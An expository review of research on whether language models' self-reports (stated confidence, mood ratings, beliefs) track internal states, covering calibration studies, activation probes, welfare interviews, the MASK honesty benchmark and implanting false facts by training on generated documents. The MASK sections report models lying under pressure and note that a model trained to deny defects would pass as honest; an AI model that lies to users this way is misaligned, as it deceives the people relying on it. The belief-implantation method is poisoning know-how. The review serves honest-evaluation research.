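Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of the three methods but the worst Brier score. It has half the resolution of agreement, though agreement takes about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence is well calibrated because it stays close to the average, like a weather forecaster who always predicts the usual chance of rain. After the researchers' adjustment, it never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task behind these figures.

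A model that always reports the same confidence also stops looking calibrated when its accuracy changes. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a model with 2 billion parameters to identify food in photographs and state its confidence. Accuracy was 99% on clean photographs and 22% on very dark ones, but average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The average probability the model assigned to the words in its answer detected errors much better than stated confidence did under most kinds of image damage. But it also barely changed on very dark photographs, where its AUROC of 0.62 was not clearly better than guessing.

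### Screening for empty answers

Psychologists know this problem from personality questionnaires. A respondent who ticks "true" for every item still gets a score on every scale, but the scores reflect that response pattern rather than the respondent's personality. Clinicians therefore check for such patterns first and don't interpret the scores if they find them. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) proposes doing the same for language models.

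The screen needs two facts about each answer, whether it was right and whether the stated confidence was at least 50%. It then uses three quantities:

- L, the share of wrong answers with high confidence
- Fp, the share of right answers with low confidence
- Fp − (1 − L), which is positive if the model doubts its right answers more often than its wrong ones

A model fails if L reaches 0.95, if Fp reaches 0.50, or if the third quantity is clearly above zero. It also fails immediately if more than 95% of its confidence reports fall on the same side of 50%. For example, suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and reports high confidence on 570 of the right answers and 300 of the wrong ones. Its L is 0.75, its Fp is 0.05, and the third quantity is −0.20, so it passes despite being overconfident.

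In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) applied the screen to seven small models on 524 questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. All seven failed, and on average 91.7% of the percentages they gave were 95 or higher. Two of them, the 3B and 7B instruct versions of Qwen2.5, were also in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, so the weak correlations there may partly reflect percentages that carried almost no information. Switching to ten labels required a new prompt, which disrupted the question-answering itself and lowered accuracy to below 5% for five models.

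Cacioli argues that rescaling can't fix reports like these, because it can't separate answers that all received the same number. The reports did retain some information about the questions, since average confidence across the models had a rank correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. The failure is specific to this combination of models and prompts, and a richer prompt might do better.

In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli screened 20 models. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Four models failed the screening, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew an answer but bet that it was right in 32.6% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 0.6%.

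This work also has a circularity problem, which Cacioli partly acknowledges. L is one minus the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws, and that share is also part of the monitoring score that L is supposed to predict. As a non-circular check, Cacioli uses the correlation between keeping an answer and being right, which averaged 0.18 for the 16 accepted models and −0.20 for the four rejected ones. But because both variables are yes-or-no, the correlation is negative exactly when the model withdraws a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. That is the screen's third criterion, and three of the four rejected models failed on it, so their correlations had to be negative.

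A companion paper, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), tests whether rejected models also fail when a user keeps only their high-confidence answers. It acknowledges that the screen and this criterion are "conceptually proximal", since both measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The screen is still useful for anyone who wants to act on confidence reports, and Cacioli does not claim that it measures internal states. A model that was certain of every answer and reported this faithfully would fail the screen.

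### Good results and bad ones

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its output probabilities requires no answer key. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* for 30 models from three families on eight classification tasks. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option. Within tasks, the correlation averaged only 0.135.

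Criticism, approval and irrelevant text placed before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the probabilities. Removing the request for a rating left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the probabilities, so asking for a rating did not seem to disturb what the rating was meant to measure.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that turns many different internal states into the same few numbers. These numbers can still be useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, weighting 16 sampled answers by their stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% for a plain majority vote to 78.3%.

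Mason and Anand (2026) report a more alarming result in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters about real facts and about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome that doesn't exist. The models stated higher confidence when they made something up, and the AUROC for using that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones was between 0.28 and 0.36. Scores that far below 0.5 are still informative, since reversing the ranking would turn 0.30 into 0.70, but a user who trusted the confident answers would do worse than one who chose at random.

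Mason and Anand give few details of this test and concentrate on an alternative, the entropy of the model's word-by-word probabilities. That measure did better overall but reversed for citations, where entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found nearly the opposite with two more capable models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). On 99 TriviaQA questions, the confidence each model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further samples reached only 0.77 and 0.79. All three samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

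With so few errors, one or two different answers could change these scores noticeably. Three extra samples allow only four levels of agreement, which puts that measure at a disadvantage. The researchers rechecked by hand only the answers that the software had marked wrong, so any wrong answers it had accepted were still counted as right.

The same study shows how much the wording of the question matters when the answer is fixed. The researchers asked each model again how sure it was of its original answers, once in different words and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the model's confidence crossed an 80% threshold, which would change whether a system using that threshold showed them to a user.

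### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If confidence is a real internal state, it should affect what a model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. In the first phase, four models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted for calibration, then separately asked the model for one of the ten labels. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain.

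GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its first-phase probabilities predicted which ones. In a statistical model, these probabilities had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the question's wording, or how easily the answer could be found on Wikipedia. The stated labels also predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probabilities, although they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

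The third phase steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting two sets of 25 questions, one where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and one where the margin was small. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model worked on other questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

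This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention. It is less certain that the direction represents confidence, because the researchers selected the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so a direction that represented only abstention could have produced a similar result. The same problem affects an analysis that attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence. The measure of that shift subtracts the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable. The first-phase figures are better evidence for a role of confidence, since the researchers collected them before abstaining was possible.

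In a final phase, the model was instructed to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but did not follow the instruction exactly. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the threshold reached about 46%.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences between the models explain part of the conflict. On questions from the same benchmark, AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.68 for Cacioli's small models and 0.94 to 0.96 for the two models in Meyer and colleagues' study. The small models gave nearly the same figure every time, around 95, so there was too little variation to show much of a relation. However, the prompts also differed, and size alone doesn't guarantee a useful report, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the validity screen.

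The studies also compare stated confidence with different measures. Ghosh and colleagues compare it with other formats and with correctness, Zhang and colleagues with output probabilities, and Kumaran and colleagues with a later decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares two of these measures directly. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answer again and decided whether to commit to showing it to a user or to abstain.

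In four models on two benchmarks, confidence labels were better at predicting whether a model would abstain than whether its answer was correct. The median AUROC difference was 0.13 for labels, 0.20 for percentages and only 0.02 for output probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to its answer. If so, a model could state high confidence in a fabrication because it was ready to commit to it, and its stated confidence could still predict whether it abstains.

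Common method variance is a concern because both the rating and the decision are replies to a question about an answer the model has just been shown. A general habit of endorsing such answers would raise both. Kumaran's activation results reduce this concern. In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision before any mention of abstaining, and predicted it better than they predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction derived from stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, which also avoids the problem with the earlier steering vector. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that the state behind the rating forms while the model answers, before any request for a rating. The question therefore seems to retrieve a state that already exists.

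It is harder to say whether that something is a readiness to commit or a poor estimate of being right. A model that was sincerely but wrongly sure of an answer would state high confidence and stick with it, and neither response would track correctness. Kumaran also removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the output probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Errors in a real estimate could produce the same result if the model acts on that estimate.

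Changing the penalty for mistakes would help distinguish a model's readiness to commit to an answer from its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. A harsher penalty should make the model less ready to commit, but it should not change the estimate. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold for abstaining, but they had already collected the stated confidence, using a prompt that didn't mention a threshold.

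## Rating questions that change the state being rated

Unlike most other self-ratings, confidence ratings can be checked against whether the answer was right. Developers and researchers also ask models to rate states that nobody can look up, such as happiness or interest. Asking for a confidence rating seemed to have little effect on a model's answer probabilities, but asking a model how happy it is changes the activations that a probe for happiness reads.

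### Self-ratings in welfare assessments

Anthropic collects self-ratings from its Claude models before release because it thinks the models might have experiences or interests that matter morally. For the assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances. The interviews started from 41 questions on subjects such as consciousness and the retirement of old models, with about 25 interviews per question. When a question touched on a possibly negative part of its situation, Mythos 5.1 also rated its sentiment from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average was 4.41, just above the neutral 4. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next version's welfare assessment, in November, contained few surprises.

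Anthropic makes no strong claim that these numbers reflect experiences. It interprets expressed emotion as it would in a human, and acknowledges that a model's character, tone, welfare and recognition of the test could all affect the results in ways Anthropic can't yet separate. In its June 2026 *System Card* for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic places more confidence in comparisons between models and in cases where independent evaluations agree.

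The average ratings for five recent models lie between 4.38 and 4.66, a range of 0.28, but Mythos 5.1's own average differed by 0.69 between interviewers who led it in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one. Using the same neutral interviewer for every model would solve this only if all models reacted to interviewers alike, but the corresponding difference was 0.85 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Opus 5.

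Anthropic compared Mythos 5's ratings with 57 probes for emotion concepts. The strongest of the 57 rank correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated", so agreement was moderate at best. The probe readings came from the turn in which the model gave its rating, so the text already included the rating question. The wording around a question affects these probes. Their emotion readings became more positive when Anthropic introduced its interview questions as coming from its model welfare team.

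In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters roughly 50 questions about consciousness, and used classifiers trained on activations to check whether the models believed their answers. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. These readings also came after the question, but that matters less here because a belief about one's own sentience should not change from one message to the next, as a mood might.

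### Measuring on both sides of the question

*Don't Ask* measured moods before the question as well as after it. It tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday matters such as meal planning, and the other 40 were meant to bring out particular moods.

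After each response, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", and separately how interested, focused and impulsive. They then deleted the question and the answer, so no rating could affect later turns. Instead of taking the digit the model produced, they averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

r = Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 9

A model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 has a probability-weighted average rating of 5.3. Using this average partly avoids the problem of models repeating a few numbers, and for three of the four states it agreed better with the probes than the single digit did.

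To build the probes, the researchers had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, for instance to be profoundly happy or profoundly sad. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses, divided each coordinate by its variance so that a few highly variable coordinates would not dominate, and scaled the result to length one. The probe score is the dot product of this direction with the activations at a given point, so a higher score means the activations look more like those of the "happy" responses.

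The researchers also tested the probes in two ways that used no ratings, which avoids criterion contamination. In one test, they steered a model in opposite directions along the probe, and a model from another company judged which response sounded happier (or more interested, focused or impulsive). It chose the expected response in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, with a median of 82%. In the other test, they told a model in mid-conversation to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, then removed the instruction and measured the probe score on the new response. The scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant for 31.

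The main comparison is between the average probe score over a response, before any rating question, and the score at the point where the model starts to answer that question. These scores could differ for other reasons, because the second comes from a single point instead of a whole response, and any new user message would change the activations somewhat. The researchers therefore took a control reading at the start of the model's next response in the original conversation, where the user had sent an ordinary message. The control reading and the reading after the rating question come from the same kind of position, so any difference between them must come from what the user wrote.

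### Ratings rise while probe scores fall

Over the ten turns, the average rating rose for all four states. The probe score rose for impulsivity but fell for happiness, interest and focus. Much of the fall happened between the first two turns, and the focus score did not clearly change after that.

The table shows averages over the eight models. Changes in probe scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the scores normally vary. The three link columns show how many SD the rating rises when the probe score is one SD higher, after adjusting for drift over the conversation.

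| State | Change in rating (points) | Change in probe score (SD) | Link before the question | Link after the question | Link after an ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Where the link was positive and significant, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating before the question and 13.6% after it. Selecting only the significant cases inflates both figures. Over all 32 combinations they are 1.0% and 8.4%, and the figure after an ordinary message is 0.5%. Even after the question, the probe doesn't explain most of the variation in the ratings.

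The ratings may be only weakly linked to the earlier reading because the question asks about "right now", while the reading covers the previous response. The researchers also asked how the model had felt while writing that response. This raised the link by at most 0.05, and it stayed at or below 0.11 for every state.

### What the question does to the activations

The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 SD relative to the control reading. A question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention feelings, moved it by the same amount.

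The question also changed how conversations ranked from least to most happy, so a researcher could not correct the scores by adding the same amount back to each one. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50. When one of the two readings followed a rating question instead, the correlation fell to 0.12, and when it followed the question about length, the correlation was 0.15.

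It is less certain that the model's mood changed. All the questions required a single digit as the whole answer, and when the researchers wanted "bored" responses, they told the model to keep them minimal. An interest probe built this way might give a low score whenever a model is about to write a very short answer. That would explain why interest shifted the most, by about five SD, and why six questions on different subjects all moved the scores in the same direction on average. A question such as "What is 3 + 4?", also answered with only a number, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

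In either case, the activations that produce the rating differ greatly from those during the conversation. Something similar can happen to people. In a 2013 study by Kassam and Mendes, cited in *Don't Ask*, people's physiological reactions to emotional situations depended on whether they were asked to report their emotions.

### Why steering still changes the ratings

The researchers also steered each model along the probe direction while it processed the conversation and the rating question. This moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state, and in the wrong direction in two. As a control, they steered two of the Llama models along 20 random directions. The probe direction had a larger effect than every random direction in only four of eight cases, so part of the steering effect may come from disturbing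 the model in any direction.

This seems to conflict with the weak link before the question, but steering acted on the whole text, including the question and the start of the answer. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers tried steering only part of the text. Steering only the response before the question moved the probe score there by 9 to 16 SD and changed the rating by 0.05 points at most. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. A model could in principle look back at its earlier activations when it produces a rating, but this one mostly did not use the information along the probe direction there. (Focus was a partial exception, since steering the entire conversation before the question produced 29% of the full effect.)

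The steering results are therefore evidence of a causal link between the activations after the question and the rating. But to measure a state, a rating must also distinguish that state from others. If a thermometer's reading rose as much with air pressure as with temperature, nobody could tell from a high reading whether the room was hot. The ratings have this problem. After the question, a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and random assignment would give 8. The average strength of the links was slightly better than chance, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe.

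The ratings also correlated with each other more than the probe scores did. Ratings of different states at the same turn had an average correlation of 0.23, while the correlation between probe scores was −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. For happiness and focus, the ratings correlated at 0.42, and the probe scores at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it. This is the sign of common method variance that Campbell and Fiske's method is meant to expose. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of how the user seemed. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to that of "the assistant", which is the same model described in the third person.

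### Could the probes be at fault?

A weak link between the probes and the ratings doesn't show which is wrong, and there are reasons to doubt the probes. The researchers trained them on single responses to instructions such as "be sad", so they may detect a sad tone rather than a sad state. Their quality also varies. The interest probe for Qwen failed one of the two validation tests, and steering harder with two of the impulsivity probes did not make the effect more recognisable to the judge. The models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected both probes and ratings.

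But bad probes would not easily explain the whole pattern. Probe readings at the start of a response predicted probe scores over the rest of it, and in 23 of the 32 combinations the prediction was strongest for the same state. The probes were therefore fairly specific even at a single point, unlike the ratings.

If the probes measure only tone, the result is narrower but still a problem for self-ratings, because a model's rating of its happiness then carries almost no information about how happy its last response sounded. The rating might follow some other state that never affects the tone of the text, but anyone claiming this would need evidence of that state.

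The link between the probe reading and the rating is stronger after the question, but harder to interpret. The reading then comes from the same computation that produces the rating, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give, which would make the agreement circular. The weak link before the question doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

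### Larger models and other questions

Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models gave ratings that were more distinct from each other and from ratings of the user. However, the ratings were not more closely linked to the state before the question, and on average each rating did not follow its own probe more closely. These trends come from three Llama models and four Gemma models. *Don't Ask* tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and used only one wording per state.

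Anthropic's ratings also differ in that they concern the model's sentiment about some part of its situation after a long interview on the subject. A question could change an attitude like that less than it changes a passing mood. But the correlations of up to 0.40 can't show this, since a reading taken along with the rating could agree with it for the reasons above. Anthropic also ran its emotion probes on each sentence of the model's responses in these interviews, so comparing the ratings with readings from before the rating question would be a better test and would require little new data.

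## Inferring belief from answers given without pressure

Unlike a model's report of how happy it is, its answer about when the Suez Canal opened can be checked against public records. This shows whether the answer is true, but not whether the model believed it, so a false answer could be a lie or an honest mistake. To separate the two, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built a benchmark called MASK. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they ask a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie, and treat the answer it gives without that reason as its belief.

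### From two answers to a lie

Every test item concerns a proposition with a known answer. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that lists current scores, includes the example of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to answer falsely, for example by putting it in charge of the zoo's publicity and having a visitor ask about the mammoths.

In separate conversations without this pressure, the software sends the model the question directly three times. If the answers match and the question has a yes-or-no answer, it also sends two related questions. Another language model extracts the answer from each response and does not count vague statements such as "some people say". If the responses conflict or state that the model doesn't know, the software classifies the model as having "no belief" about the proposition.

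The model lies if its answer under pressure (S) differs from its neutral answer (B), and it is inaccurate if B differs from the truth (T).

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer under pressure (S) | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | Yes | Yes |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | Yes | No |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | No | Yes |
| Mammoths | No mammoths | No | No |

In the last row, the model tells the visitor the truth but contradicts its own belief, so it counts as lying. The full definition of a lie also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they don't check the intent separately.

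### Scores in 2025 and since

In the original tests of 30 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 27% of the items, GPT-4o on 45% and Grok 2 on 63%. Every model gave openly honest answers on fewer than half of them. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (correlation of −0.60).

Later models do much better. The best honesty score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished items, is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reaches 95% with its reasoning mode on.

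The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the original tests, had the lowest lie rate, at 13%. It was openly honest on only 14% of items, and on the other 73% it evaded the question or had no stable belief. Its honesty score is therefore 87%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Ren and colleagues excluded items on which a model had no belief, the negative relation between computing power and honesty weakened but did not disappear. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

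### Where the circle closes

MASK infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral prompts and judges its honesty by whether its answers under pressure agree. A model that gives the same falsehood in both settings therefore counts as honest, whatever the reason. For example, if a developer trained a model to deny a product's defects in every conversation, its neutral answers would deny them too, and MASK would classify the denials as sincere mistakes.

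Asking three times doesn't help when a model has been trained to deny something, because a well-trained denial is consistent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that questioning a model in several ways is often enough to find out what it believes, but may fail when the model is keeping up a lie.

MASK has no belief question for 27% of the leaderboard's items. In these items, the pressure prompt supplies the relevant facts, and MASK assumes that the model believes them.

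This circularity matters more when developers train models to score well. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI defines deception as the rate at which the model lies, measures it with MASK, and reduces it by training the model to be honest. xAI has also used the score as a condition for release, although the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% when the limit was 50%. In principle, training could lower this rate by changing the neutral answers instead of the pressured ones. A fall in accuracy would reveal this on questions with settled answers, but not on disputed questions, which have no answer key.

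### What the comparison can still show

Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things the way people do. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure and it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. The neutral setting removes the only incentive the experimenters know about, which is the one they created. If a model's stable answer changes under pressure, the pressure prompt is the likely cause. Circularity is therefore a bigger problem when concluding that a model is honest than when concluding that it lied.

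The MASK paper also reports two checks of the benchmark. In the first, verdicts from hand-labelling 150 examples agreed with the software's in 86.4% of cases. This shows that the software reads responses fairly well, but not that the neutral answers are beliefs. The second check followed GPT-4o's pressured answers with a message that took it out of its role and asked about what it had just said. Its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. But this follow-up is another unpressured question to the same model, so common method variance could explain much of the agreement.

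Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which Ren and colleagues count as support for studying beliefs in language models. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) instead used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and found that consistency did not improve with size alone.

Some evidence comes from outside the question-and-answer format. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took steering vectors for honesty from other scenarios and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B on MASK. The honesty score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The vectors' effect is apparently not specific to MASK's prompts, though they could be changing the model's willingness to play a role rather than its honesty.

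Results from a deception game are less encouraging for MASK. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which an "imposter" deceives the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had high MASK scores but won as the imposter about as often as the average model, and the study does not claim that MASK predicts success in that role. This isn't strong evidence against MASK, since a model can be good at deception in a game and still be unwilling to lie to a user.

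### Changed answers that may not be lies

A model can also contradict its neutral answer without lying. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they doubt that it was simply following instructions. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. Under MASK's rule, Gemini's answer would still count as a lie because it differs from its usual one.

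Role-play causes a similar problem. In one MASK item, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with fiction that described the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the model may be writing false dialogue as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

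Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use. All but the smallest, Gemma 3 27B, rated most categories of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asking the question may have made the models more suspicious. Still, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the persona in MASK's prompts, which suggests that it had not believed the story.

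Ren and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by excluding obvious fiction and prompts that offer new evidence for a falsehood. The examples from Smith and colleagues suggest that this did not fully work, so MASK can wrongly count a model as lying or as honest.

### What would make a state a belief?

Deciding which verdicts are wrong requires an account of belief that doesn't depend on MASK. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false supposition isn't.

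In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that tracking the truth may help a language model predict text. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because it is useful. Some sceptics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it.

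Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't spend its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs in the activations. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy, meaning that the state is mostly right about things the model should know
- Coherence, meaning that it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence
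- Uniformity, meaning that the same method of reading it works across subjects
- Use, meaning that the model relies on it when producing output

MASK's repeated and related questions test some aspects of coherence, but only in the model's answers. To test whether the model uses a representation as a belief, a researcher has to intervene on its activations. Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If the researcher pushes the model's activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the $75 player as cheaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

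### Why truth probes fail to generalise

Early attempts to read beliefs from activations relied on one requirement at a time. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes were highly accurate on new subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing gives about 50%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

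The probes had evidently learned something that only correlated with truth in the original data. Adding negations to the training data may fix that fault, but researchers can label only settled claims. For these claims, truth largely coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or widely accepted by scientists.

Burns and colleagues avoided labels by relying on coherence. Their method looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to 1:

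p(x) + p(not x) = 1

Truth satisfies this equation, but so do many other properties. If a probe detects what most Westerners believe, it might give a popular misconception 0.9 and its negation 0.1. These scores still sum to 1, even though the false statement gets the higher one. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed when they reworded sentences using negations.

Later work may explain the trouble with negation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models have two truth-related directions, one of which depends on whether a sentence is negated. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let a and b be the weights a probe gives to the two directions. In a simple version, the probe's score is (a + b)t for ordinary sentences and (a − b)t for negated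 ones. Training only on ordinary sentences constrains the sum a + b but not the individual weights. If a and b are equal, the probe gives every negated sentence a score of 0, whether it is true or false.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. In large models, probes detected truth well, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, a significant weakness given how the earlier probes failed. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, including one that requires only a state with roughly the right role.

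Even when a probe succeeds, it may be unclear which direction in the activations to test to see whether the model uses it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods identified types of failure in medical answers almost equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, but found different directions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds controls to its probes, including a probe trained on shuffled labels and a classifier given only the words. These controls can reveal a bad probe, but passing them doesn't show that a probe measures belief.

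### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that reading activations cannot settle this without evidence about behaviour. They contrast belief with acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. An accepted claim could meet all four requirements, since it affects what the lawyer says, applies to many subjects and has to fit with other claims.

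Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should stay the same across settings and respond to evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary both the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does. MASK varies the stakes through its pressure prompts but deliberately does not change the evidence. The model's answers to neutral prompts could therefore be claims it merely accepts while playing a helpful assistant.

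Herrmann and Levinstein turned to activations because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. Friedman and Duede return to behaviour because activations can be interpreted in too many ways. These positions are compatible if researchers collect both kinds of evidence about the same belief.

### False facts that researchers put in

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with beliefs they had tried to implant. An implanted fact, like a trained marker for test recognition, gives the experimenter a label that does not come from the model's own reports. They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

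The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to selected weights, and training on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents so that the model would not bring up the fact everywhere.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far the false fact spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model directly by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and having Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

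Prompting and document training both made models use the false facts in these tasks, while direct edits mostly failed. The prompted models often abandoned the facts when challenged, but the document-trained models kept most of theirs, except for some of the most absurd ones. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect on facts implanted by document training.

Any method that relies on unpressured answers can miss differences that appear only when models are challenged. Before they were challenged, a prompted model and a document-trained one could give the same false answer, so MASK might have assigned them the same belief based on their answers to its neutral questions. Unpressured answers can also conflict with each other. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated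 it.

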